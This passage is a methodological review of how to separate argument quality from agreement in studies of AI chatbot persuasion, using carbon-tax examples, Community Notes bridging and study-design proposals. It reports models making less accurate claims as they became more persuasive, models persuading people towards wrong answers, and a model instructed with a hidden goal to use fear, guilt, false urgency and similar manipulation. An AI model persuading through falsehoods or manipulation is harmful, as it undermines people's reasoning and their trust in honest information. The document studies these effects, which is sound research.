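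The number of claims a chatbot makes cannot fully explain how persuasive it is. In one test, researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade most, and the chatbot sent that one. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so the selected replies must have been more persuasive mostly for other reasons.

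The instructions and training methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate.

The 2026 experiments tested the role of information more directly. Across four studies with 6,923 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

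The researchers therefore made some of the AI systems write at human length and speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points. The restricted systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against the AI.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (both figures are R-squared values). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate.

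The gap between those two figures is weak evidence for that on its own, because persuaders who make more claims usually also make more that are accurate, and 13 groups are too few to separate the two counts well. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether recipients felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

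The length and speed limits also changed several things at once. People who wait a minute and a half for each reply have more time to think of objections, and they may lose interest. The debaters' training provides a small test of the effect of making more claims without those changes. After training, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, and their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The 2025 rate would predict a rise of about half a point, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out that it is wrong.

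In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues told some models to argue with information and others only to persuade. The first experiment used the 2025 information instruction. Overall, telling models to use information gave no advantage. It appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with the instruction and 17 without it. GPT-5 raised the share by 11 points with the instruction and 20 without it. How well the number of claims predicts persuasion may depend on the model and the instruction.

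### What a count of claims leaves out

Even a perfect count of accurate claims would measure only part of an argument's quality. In the carbon-tax argument, the count could include the claim that the tax would cut emissions, but not the claim that we owe future people protection, which the argument needs but fact-checkers can't verify. A speaker could also raise the count by accurately stating the price of petrol in four countries, without improving the argument. Under the standard that premises should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient, fact-checking tests only whether some premises are acceptable.

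People can be persuaded by a false claim without reasoning badly. Someone who hears that a carbon tax halved a country's emissions at no cost to the poor, and has no reason to doubt it, would be sensible to think better of carbon taxes, because the claim would be a good reason to do so if it were true. The accuracy results are strong evidence that people in these conversations could not spot false claims, but much weaker evidence that they ignored reasons.

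Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and say that their data cannot distinguish them:

- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- More claims make it likelier that a person will meet the argument to which she is most receptive.
- People take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Only someone persuaded in the first way would be adding up the evidence, while someone who judged the case by how much material it contained would be taking what Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route to persuasion.

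How long the effects lasted is an indirect test of whether the AI systems' long, rapid messages merely overwhelmed people. Attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so if they had, the AI systems' effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 of the participants in the opinion studies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Most of both effects had gone, but the AI systems' effect kept a larger share of its original size, 14% compared with 5%. That comparison is rough because the remaining human effect was indistinguishable from zero.

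### Scoring the strategies in a conversation

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify their ten strategies rather than choosing them in advance. They gave it small batches of conversations from more and less persuasive models, asked what might explain the difference, and merged its recurring suggestions into the ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then scored how prominent each one was in every conversation, from 1 to 5. A research assistant checked 100 conversations, and the human and model scores were positively correlated for all ten strategies, though agreement was lower for some, including hedging.

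The table shows the strategies with the clearest results and also includes evidence for comparison. The last column gives the difference in opinion change, on a five-point scale, associated with one extra point of prominence.

| Strategy | Difference in opinion change |
|---|---|
| Suggesting action, such as signing a petition | +0.38 |
| Citing sources, evidence and numbers | +0.01 (not significant) |
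| Admitting uncertainty or trade-offs | −0.12 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.33 |

By most standards, a good argument should deal with objections and admit real costs. Here, conversations with more of either were less persuasive. But a chatbot rebuts people who resist it and suggests a petition to people who have started to agree, so this result doesn't show that good arguing makes a chatbot less persuasive. Chen and colleagues warn that the strategies may have followed from people's receptiveness and that these are not estimates of cause and effect.

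The same problem would affect outside ratings of quality if the raters read whole conversations. Suppose two people talk to the same chatbot about the carbon tax. One accepts its opening argument, and the chatbot adds supporting evidence. The other raises the tax's effect on poor households, and the chatbot spends the rest of the conversation making concessions. The chatbot's case will probably look better in the first transcript, partly because of how that person responded. A rater would also see the first person agree, which may make the arguments seem stronger than they were.

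### When the person persuaded rates the arguments

Recipients have a more serious conflict because they rate the arguments just after the conversation that may have convinced them, and the agreement effect can then raise their ratings. If a persuader wins someone over by being quick, friendly or flattering, that person may call the arguments strong because they now agree with the conclusion.

In an invented example, two persuaders use the same arguments, so argument quality is equal. One replies at once, and the other takes 90 seconds, by which time some people have stopped paying attention. People who end up convinced rate the arguments 80 out of 100, and everyone else rates them 50.

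| | Fast persuader | Slow persuader |
|---|---|---|
| People convinced, out of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Rating from each convinced person | 80 | 80 |
| Rating from each unconvinced person | 50 | 50 |
| Average rating | 68 | 59 |

The fast persuader gets nine more points for identical arguments because it convinced more people. A researcher who saw only the top and bottom rows might get the causation backwards and conclude that it convinced more people because it argued better. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the nine-point gap but would not remove it.

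Comparing the ratings of convinced people would work in this case, because they all give an 80. It could mislead in a real experiment, because a poor argument might convince only the people who are easiest to impress, and they would rate almost anything highly.

This confound matters for one of the main results from 2026. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's responses to human length and speed, recipients' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4, while they rated the AI 7.5 points more human. The researchers see the larger falls for arguments and learning as a sign that the limits mainly reduced the information in the conversation.

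The ratings fell by different amounts, but this could happen even if recipients were only reporting how convinced they felt. Someone who has changed her mind has an obvious reason to say that the arguments were strong, and less reason to say that she enjoyed herself.

Earlier research gives a rough idea of how much of the 11.8-point fall could be due to agreement. In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, ratings from the strongest supporters and opponents differed by 39% of the scale's range. The limits on the AI reduced opinion change by 4.2 points out of 100. If ratings rise in proportion to agreement, that should lower them by about 1.6 points. Having just been persuaded by a speaker may well affect ratings more than a long-held opinion does, but the effect would have to be about seven times as large to explain the whole fall.

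So recipients probably did notice a difference in what they read, but it may have been a difference in the number of claims. A reader who gets 37 claims can honestly rate the case as stronger than a reader who gets 12 does, even if the average claim is no better.

The evidence for the confound is clearer in the last of the 2026 studies, on donations to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional fundraisers, and recipients could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average. The researchers had told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Recipients then rated their partner on seven strategies, including stirring emotions, prompting people to plan how they would act, and building up from small commitments to larger ones.

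Recipients rated the AI above the fundraisers on all seven. The largest gaps were for planning (15.0 points) and escalating commitment (12.6), both larger than the gap for the kind of information the AI had been told to provide (10.3), so the AI may have strayed from its instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings show how recipients perceived their partner rather than what the partner did, and that the uniformly high scores may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". Recipients also said that the AI had made stronger arguments than the fundraisers, and the same caution surely applies to that rating.

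### When the stronger message also suits the audience

Researchers could avoid relying on recipients' ratings by returning to messages that a pretest has sorted into strong and weak. On a value-laden issue, however, the strong message may also appeal to values that more of the audience hold. If it then persuades more people, researchers can't tell whether they responded to its better support or to its appeal to their values.

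Two hypothetical messages argue for a carbon tax, one because it would protect future people and the other because it would reduce dependence on foreign oil. The evidence for each is equally good. In an audience of 100, 70 people care mainly about future generations and 30 mainly about national independence. Each person moves 10 points towards the tax after reading the message about their main concern, and 2 points after reading the other.

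| Message | Average change with 70 and 30 | Average change with 30 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects future people | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Reduces dependence on foreign oil | 4.4 | 7.6 |

If researchers pretested the messages on people similar to the first audience, they would label the message about future generations strong and the other weak. The experiment would match those labels, with a gap of 3.2 points, although neither message is better supported. With the other audience, the labels and the result would both reverse. A researcher who used only the first audience might report that the public responds to good arguments.

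People in this example are responding reasonably, since someone who cares about future generations has more reason to support the tax if it protects them. But the 3.2-point gap does not measure what the researcher wanted to know, which is whether people respond to how well reasons support a conclusion, by a standard that someone with other values could also apply.

Value fit could also explain why making more claims persuades people, since fitting a listener's values is one way an argument can be the one they are most receptive to. If each claim has a 5% chance of touching on something that matters a great deal to the listener, the chance that at least one does so is 46% after 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹²) and 85% after 37 (1 − 0.95³⁷). This increase occurs even if the persuader chooses claims at random and the claims in the longer conversation are no better than those in the shorter one.

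Tailoring arguments to the listener has had modest results. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each participant's views, and in some versions about their politics and background. On average, this added 0.43 points of opinion change, and no method added more than one point. Moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

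These results are evidence against the idea that AI systems persuade mainly by studying a person and appealing to her values. The problem with strong and weak messages remains, because one message may happen to suit most of the audience without any tailoring. Every chatbot in the comparison could also learn something about a participant's concerns from her replies, even without the extra information.

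Chen and colleagues' scores also suggest that appeals to values may persuade people as much as evidence does. Models given the plain instruction relied more on moral appeals, while those given the information instruction relied more on sources and numbers. In the second experiment, each instruction changed the share of people taking the chatbot's side on the minimum wage by 14 percentage points. The researchers did not assign moral appeals at random, so they cannot say what those appeals contributed.

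### Questions with known answers

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can test whether people respond to good reasons without anyone rating an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered them all and then discussed five with an adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. If people respond to good reasons, advisers should persuade them more often when arguing for right answers, because good reasons for those are usually easier to find.

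The table covers conversations in which the adviser argued against the participant's original answer. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second.

| Adviser | Success with right answers | Success with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, four experiments combined | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
| Language model, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
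| Other participants, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

If a model is equally likely to argue for either answer and persuades someone, the figures in the top row imply a 53% chance that its answer is right. For a human adviser, the chance is 66%. A model's success in persuading someone was therefore almost no evidence that it was correct. Models and people may not really differ here, because the difference between their truth advantages in the fourth experiment was not statistically significant. The combined analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance.

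The advantage of right answers depended on how sure people were beforehand. Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about one percentage point for participants who had been 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of the 17 points came from people who had been right to begin with and were harder to talk out of their answer. Apparent sensitivity to good arguments may therefore be largely the effect of what people already knew.

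One comparison does suggest that the reasons mattered, because right answers had an advantage only when the model could argue for them. In the third experiment, some participants had a conversation with the model and others saw only a message saying that a particular answer was correct. Among participants who never learned the right answers, conversations on the first four questions succeeded 81% of the time when the model argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. The messages alone succeeded 25% of the time with right answers and 32% with wrong ones.

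Part of this advantage may arise because wrong answers are harder for the persuader to defend. Models gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations in which it was wrong, and in one of 1,467 in which it was right. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded more than half the time. With the conversations in which the model conceded excluded, the overall advantage in the combined analysis was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

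A true conclusion can also be supported by a bad argument. Human advisers arguing for the right answer made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as the claim that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". If such an adviser wins someone over, the experiment counts it as persuasion towards the truth, even though the argument was bad. The design usefully measures whether persuasion leads people to true beliefs, but it doesn't measure whether they respond to good arguments.

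The known answers also provide a check on recipients' ratings. In the second experiment, the adviser was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others, but nobody told participants which adviser they had. Afterwards, they rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things on a seven-point scale. The reliable adviser averaged 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0. Participants had noticed some difference, yet the unreliable adviser persuaded them on the final question almost as often (89%, compared with 90%).

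Researchers can use this design for factual questions in a policy dispute if someone has established the answer, such as whether the payments from a carbon tax leave most poor households better off. There is no agreed answer about how much weight those households should get relative to future generations, so researchers cannot fill in the two columns for that question.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

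Akbulut and colleagues instead looked for bad ways of persuading. They define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

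Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers did not instruct it to manipulate people and told it not to deceive them. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

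A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly.

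The researchers reached that result without rating the quality of arguments. They counted tactics and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for reasons other than manipulation.

The researchers would need to rate the quality of the arguments to show that any of the persuasion was rational. A reply can avoid all eight manipulative tactics and still give an irrelevant reason or make a false claim. Even if 91% of the second model's replies contained no manipulative tactic, fewer may have given sound reasons. By the researchers' own definition of rational persuasion, someone would have to judge whether the facts were relevant and the evidence trustworthy, and on policy questions that judgment raises all the difficulties of rating arguments.

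Even counting tactics can depend on the rater's views. A chatbot arguing for a carbon tax might warn that without the tax, today's children will live with deadly heat. A rater who accepts the forecast may count this as a relevant premise about consequences, while one who thinks it exaggerated may count it as an appeal to fear. Some tactics, such as a false deadline, are easier to identify whatever the rater thinks of the policy. But to identify appeals to fear and guilt, which were among the most frequent tactics in these conversations, the rater must first decide how much there is to fear and who is to blame.

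## Study designs that separate quality from agreement

Researchers can't stop people's opinions from affecting their ratings, but they can design a study so that the effect is the same for both things being compared, or so that it can be measured and corrected for. The six designs below do this in different ways. Each relies on an assumption that can fail, so a careful study would use several together.

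### Damaging an argument in a known way

The simplest design keeps the conclusion the same and changes only the support for it. A researcher writes a competent argument, makes a copy with a defined flaw, and compares the ratings of the two. Supporters of the conclusion will tend to rate both versions higher than opponents do, so raters' opinions largely don't affect the difference between the two ratings.

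For the carbon tax, the versions could share a value premise and a conclusion and differ only in the evidence that the tax would cut emissions. These sentences are invented:

| Version | What the argument offers as evidence |
|---|---|
| Intact | Emissions fell by 12% in a country that adopted the tax and stayed level in similar countries that didn't. |
| No evidence | People have discussed carbon taxes for many years, both here and in other countries with similar economies. |
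| Circular | The tax would bring emissions down because the country would then release less carbon dioxide than it does now. |
| Confounded | Emissions fell by 12% in a country that adopted the tax in the same year as it closed its largest coal power stations. |

The second version includes irrelevant material because raters might otherwise mark it down for being short.

Hopkins and colleagues put circular restatements into scientific explanations, and participants clearly preferred the versions without them. Deans-Browne and colleagues used a subtler flaw in political arguments. They built each inconsistent argument from statements in the good arguments for both sides, so each statement was good and only the combination was flawed.

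*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used the design in an AI persuasion experiment. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a model that argued against it. For one group, the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said the theory was false. This was the only change that substantially reduced the model's effect. Roughly halving the length of its replies did not, so having less to read probably doesn't explain the reduction.

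Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this is better evidence that reasons matter than a correlation between persuasion and the number of claims. But the instruction removed evidence, counterarguments and reasoning at once. The experiment also did not compare good evidence with bad, so a model that gave plausible falsehoods would still have counted as giving evidence. Conspiracy theories are mostly about facts, so the result may not carry over to disputes about values.

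The design assumes that people on both sides would agree that the change makes the argument worse. That is reasonable if the researcher makes the argument circular, but not if the researcher removes an appeal to future generations, which some raters would consider an improvement. Readers must also be able to notice the flaw. The Nijmegen students who read about the oral exam hardly ever mentioned the planted weaknesses, so equal ratings may only mean that raters missed the flaw. A researcher can check by asking raters, after they have rated the text, whether they can find a problem in it.

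Even when it works, the design measures sensitivity to one flaw in arguments for one conclusion. It cannot show how the best argument for the tax compares with the best argument against it.

### Keeping the sentences and reversing the conclusion

A researcher can instead keep the reasons and change the conclusion. Half the raters read a passage that ends "So we should adopt the tax", and the other half read the same passage ending "So we should reject the tax". The passage has to include considerations on both sides, or one of the endings would be absurd.

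The study needs raters from both sides, as these invented average ratings show:

| | "Adopt" version | "Reject" version | Preference for "adopt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| Opponents | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

On average, the two groups prefer "adopt" by 0.5 points, which suggests that the passage supports that conclusion slightly better. Beyond that difference, each group favours its own conclusion by one point. This calculation assumes that the two groups are equally biased. A researcher who had only the supporters' ratings might attribute their whole 1.5-point preference to agreement.

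The third experiment in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* used this design, but the researchers changed the order of the sentences as well as the conclusion. Readers may assume that a writer puts the decisive consideration at the end, so a later study could change only the last sentence.

Raters could also prefer different endings because they sincerely give the considerations different weights. One test is to ask them how believable a single factual claim in the passage is, such as its figure for household costs. The claim is identical in both versions, and its credibility shouldn't depend on how much anyone cares about household costs. If supporters find the figure less believable when the passage ends with "reject", the conclusion has affected how they judge the evidence.

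### Rating the parts separately

An overall score hides which part of an argument a rater dislikes. Researchers can ask about the parts instead, as in this invented example with a supporter and an opponent of the tax:

| Question | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the tax would cut emissions? | 80% | 75% |
| Do you accept that we owe future people protection from climate damage? (1–7) | 7 | 2 |
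| If both claims were true, how well would they support adopting the tax? (1–7) | 5 | 5 |
| How good is the argument overall? (1–7) | 6 | 3 |

The overall scores differ by three points, but nearly all the disagreement is about the value premise. A researcher comparing how well arguments support their conclusions should use the third answer.

Areni and Lutz needed separate questions of this kind to find that the classic strong and weak messages seemed to differ only in desirability. Researchers should write out the value premise in full, because annotators in a study by Homayounirad and colleagues often disagreed about which value an argument relied on.

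The method depends on whether raters can grant a premise they reject, and the evidence on similar instructions is discouraging. Stanovich and West told participants to assume that the facts were correct. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, participants rated how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Participants' beliefs still affected their ratings in both studies.

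Raters may find it harder to grant a value for the sake of argument than to grant a fact. A rater can easily imagine that the tax would cut emissions by a fifth. But if she doesn't think future people have a claim on her, she has to imagine both that they do and how strong that claim is. It might help to attribute the value to someone else, as in "Ana believes that we owe future people protection. How good a reason do these facts give Ana to support the tax?" Researchers would have to test whether raters find that easier.

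Researchers can test whether raters follow the instruction to grant the premises by including an argument that is valid as written. The carbon-tax argument becomes valid with the three extra premises from the start of this report, including the premise that the tax's costs don't outweigh its benefits. Anyone who grants all the premises should give it full marks for how well they support the conclusion. Some people will fail to see that it is valid whatever their politics, as the syllogism experiments showed, so researchers should look at the gap between the two sides' ratings. If supporters of the tax give the valid version an average of 6.5 and opponents give it 5, then a gap of 1.5 points on an ordinary argument may show only that opponents are not granting its premises.

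Even the third question does not completely separate support from values, because raters of the ordinary carbon-tax argument still have to fill in the unstated step about costs. The researcher can give them figures for the costs, but raters have to decide for themselves how much those costs matter.

### Fitting a model with quality and agreement in it

When raters from both sides judge arguments for both sides, a researcher can estimate the effects of quality and agreement together. Statisticians call this a crossed design. A simple model for it is:

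rating = average + *b* × quality + *g* × (side × belief) + rater effect + argument effect + error

The terms work as follows:

- **Quality** is +½ for an argument labelled strong and −½ for one labelled weak, so *b* is the average gap between strong and weak arguments.
- **Side** is +1 for an argument in favour of the tax and −1 for one against it. **Belief** runs from −3 for the firmest opponents to +3 for the firmest supporters. Their product is positive whenever the rater agrees with the conclusion, and *g* is the rise in the rating for each point of agreement.
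- **The rater effect** allows for people who mark everything generously or harshly.
- **The argument effect** allows for texts that are better or worse than others with the same label, perhaps because they are more clearly written. Without it, a hundred ratings of one excellent text could look like a hundred pieces of evidence about strong arguments in general.
- **The error** is whatever remains, such as a misread sentence.

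In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, *b* was 0.79 for good and inconsistent arguments, and *g* was about 0.325. The table uses these values for the carbon tax, with an assumed average of 3.5 and the rater and argument effects set to zero.

| Argument | Firmest supporter | Firmest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Good, for the tax | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Inconsistent, for the tax | 4.1 | 2.1 |
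| Good, against the tax | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Inconsistent, against the tax | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Both raters can tell good arguments from inconsistent ones, but each prefers an inconsistent argument for her own side to a good argument for the other side. To test whether agreement also makes people worse at spotting flaws, a researcher can add a quality × side × belief interaction, as Deans-Browne and colleagues did.

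Having both supporters and opponents of the tax rate arguments on each side helps the model separate the effect of agreement from some people's habit of giving high marks. If supporters read only arguments for the tax and opponents only arguments against it, everyone would agree with everything they read, and the researcher could hardly tell the two effects apart.

In *Predicting Bias in the Evaluation of Unlabeled Political Arguments*, Diana, Stamper and Koedinger (2019) fitted a similar model to 60 Americans' ratings of 20 short arguments. They estimated how closely each rater's answers to a moral values questionnaire matched the values suggested by an argument's wording, rather than asking for opinions on each issue. For example, two arguments appealed to respect for authority. The weak one credited a school district's high test scores to its rule that students must call adults "Sir" or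 "Ma'am". The stronger one reported that suspensions in another district had risen for five years and then fallen by 10% after it hired police officers.

The match between values had a larger effect than quality did. But Diana and colleagues warn that "high" and "low" quality were subjective labels, so they could not compare the two effects objectively.

In every use of the model, *b* measures how closely raters' marks follow the labels. If an opponent of the tax relabelled the texts, *b* could change even though no rater had changed a mark. When the labels come from a pretest or an expert panel, *b* measures how far raters share the reactions of that group. It is easiest to interpret when the labels record flaws that were added deliberately and that people on both sides recognise, such as a circular premise. Where the labels are disputed, the researcher can have a supporter and an opponent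 label the arguments independently and report *b* for each set of labels.

The model also doesn't explain *g*, which may combine sincere prior beliefs, differences in values and loyalty to a side.

### When a balanced panel fails

A balanced panel gave the right answers in the earlier example because supporters and opponents were equally biased. Now suppose that supporters of the tax shift their ratings by two points on a seven-point scale and opponents by only one, perhaps because the supporters care more about the issue.

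| Argument | Worth | Supporters | Opponents | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for the tax | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Weak, for the tax | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Strong, against the tax | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak, against the tax | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The strong argument against the tax and the weak argument for it both get a rating of 3.5. If supporters were any more biased, the weak argument would get the higher rating.

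A panel with two opponents for every supporter would recover the true values in this example. But a researcher could choose that ratio only if she already knew how biased each side was, and she can't learn that from the ratings. The ratings would be the same if each side were biased by 1.5 points and the arguments for the tax really were one point better. The strong argument for the tax would then have a true value of 4.5 and the strong one against it 3.5, but supporters would still rate them 6 and 2, and opponents 3 and 5.

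To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher needs some arguments she knows are equally good. She could write two arguments that contain the same arithmetical mistake, one exaggerating the tax's benefits and the other its costs. Any difference between how supporters and opponents treat the favourable and unfavourable mistakes would then be a difference in bias. This assumes that each side is about as biased on the real arguments as on these test items.

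Matching the two sides on strength of opinion should also help, since Taber and Lodge found larger effects among people with stronger views. A panel with equal numbers of passionate supporters and lukewarm opponents could still favor the supporters' side.

The method has a good record on factual questions. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which small, politically balanced groups of online workers predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Researchers could check the groups' answers against the fact-checkers' verdicts, but they have no comparable check for a dispute about values.

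### Counting only what both sides rate highly

One design counts an argument as strong only if both sides rate it highly, instead of averaging their ratings. The largest system that works this way is Community Notes (originally Birdwatch) on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are.

In an early version, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large or well-organised group could get its favourite notes approved. The method that replaced it, known as bridging, looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik and colleagues predict each rating with this formula:

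rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program's model closely resembles the regression model. The product of the viewpoints corresponds to side × belief, and the note's helpfulness is what remains after accounting for viewpoint. But nobody has to label the notes or ask the raters about their politics, because the program places raters on a line according to who tends to agree with whom. It also penalises large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to helpfulness. A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to be published.

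Suppose that 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. Each rater's leniency plus the overall average is 0.4, and viewpoint is +1 for left-leaning raters and −1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Note's helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint | +0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.0 | 0.9 |
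| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 90% | 90% |

Both notes would pass the old 84% rule, but only the bridging note has a helpfulness score above 0.40.

Wojcik and colleagues tested bridging in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. The researchers had used that survey to choose among several methods, which may have inflated the result for bridging, the method they chose. In a later survey, people who saw bridging notes were 26% less likely to agree with the post. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful than notes chosen in other ways.

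Researchers can use a simpler version when rating arguments, because they can ask raters which side they are on. They average each side's ratings separately and require both averages to be above a cut-off. Agreement is unlikely to explain high ratings from opponents, so an argument that passes very likely has some merit.

The drawback is that good arguments can fail. If most opponents of the tax deny that we owe future people protection, they won't give high marks to even a well-made argument that assumes we do. The arguments that pass will tend to appeal to shared values, such as saving money, and may not address the main point of dispute.

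Results from Community Notes are consistent with this. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that only around 10% of notes are rated helpful enough to be displayed, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) mentions evidence that more polarising posts are less likely to receive a displayed note. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 8.7% of those about climate and 6.7% about immigration. Worse writing in notes on divisive topics could explain some of the difference.

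Andreou and Sirivianos also show that dividing people into two political camps can be too simple. In 212.9 million ratings of notes on X, they found a second dimension of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the left from the right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. They leave open whether X should publish more of these notes. Supporters of a carbon tax could likewise be split between people who trust economists' forecasts and people who don't, and a study of carbon-tax arguments that only compared supporters with opponents would miss this.

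Researchers can avoid one source of wrongly rejected arguments by assigning arguments from both sides to every rater, rather than letting raters choose what to rate, as volunteers on X do. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in computer simulations that the Community Notes method suppressed only about 1% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note. Suppression was higher when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side or varied more in leniency.

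Unequal bias remains a problem, though. In the last table of supporters' and opponents' ratings, the lower rating is 3 for the strong argument for the tax, but 2 for both the strong argument against it and the weak argument for it. Any cut-off that admits the strong argument against the tax will also admit the weak argument for it.

It therefore makes sense to call an argument weak only when both sides mark it down, and to leave it unclassified when it divides them. Community Notes has a similar middle category, "needs more ratings", for notes that score between −0.08 and 0.40.

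### A persuasion study on the carbon tax

Suppose researchers want to know whether people respond to the quality of an AI system's arguments about a carbon tax. In the experiments described earlier, recipients rated arguments after the conversation that might have convinced them. A better study would have other people rate the arguments before anyone is persuaded.

**The arguments.** The researchers write eight arguments, four for the tax and four against it, which appeal to different values. Each has an intact version and a damaged version in which the evidence no longer supports the factual premise, as in the coal power station example. The two versions have the same conclusion, value premise, length and number of checkable claims, so neither value fit nor the amount of information can explain a difference in persuasion between them.

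Equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a position, matched on strength of opinion, rate arguments from both sides. They state their own views a week before rating. No rater sees both versions of the same argument, because comparing them would reveal the study's purpose. Raters answer the separate questions about facts, values and support.

The raters don't know who or what wrote the texts, which versions are damaged, or what other raters think. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that displaying a note made later ratings of it more polarised, which gives some support for hiding other raters' views. The raters see only the arguments, because a transcript would show how a recipient had reacted.

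The researchers keep a pair only if supporters and opponents both give the intact version a higher mark for support, by a margin fixed in advance. This applies bridging to the difference between the two versions' marks rather than to the marks themselves, so arguments that rest on disputed values can stay in the study. An opponent who thinks we owe future people nothing may give both versions of a climate policy argument low marks, but she can still see that a comparison with similar countries is better evidence than a fall in emissions that coincided with the closing of coal power stations.

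In the persuasion experiment, new participants rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100, read one randomly chosen argument from the AI system, and rate their support again. A live conversation would be more realistic, but the AI system might repair a damaged argument when someone questioned it. Using a single message probably doesn't lose much, since Costello and colleagues found that replacing their dialogue with one tailored message did not substantially reduce its effect. As in their study, a control group would talk to the AI system about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, because people with extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again.

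**What to register in advance.** Before recruiting these participants, the researchers publish the following:

- all the texts, every rating and the rule for selecting pairs;
- the main comparison, which is the difference in persuasion between intact and damaged versions;
- the rules for excluding participants, and the number they will recruit;
- the smallest difference they would consider important.

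The sample has to be large. If changes in support have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between versions. That is 3,140 people in all, not counting the control group. Testing whether the difference is two points larger for supporters than for opponents would take about four times as many.

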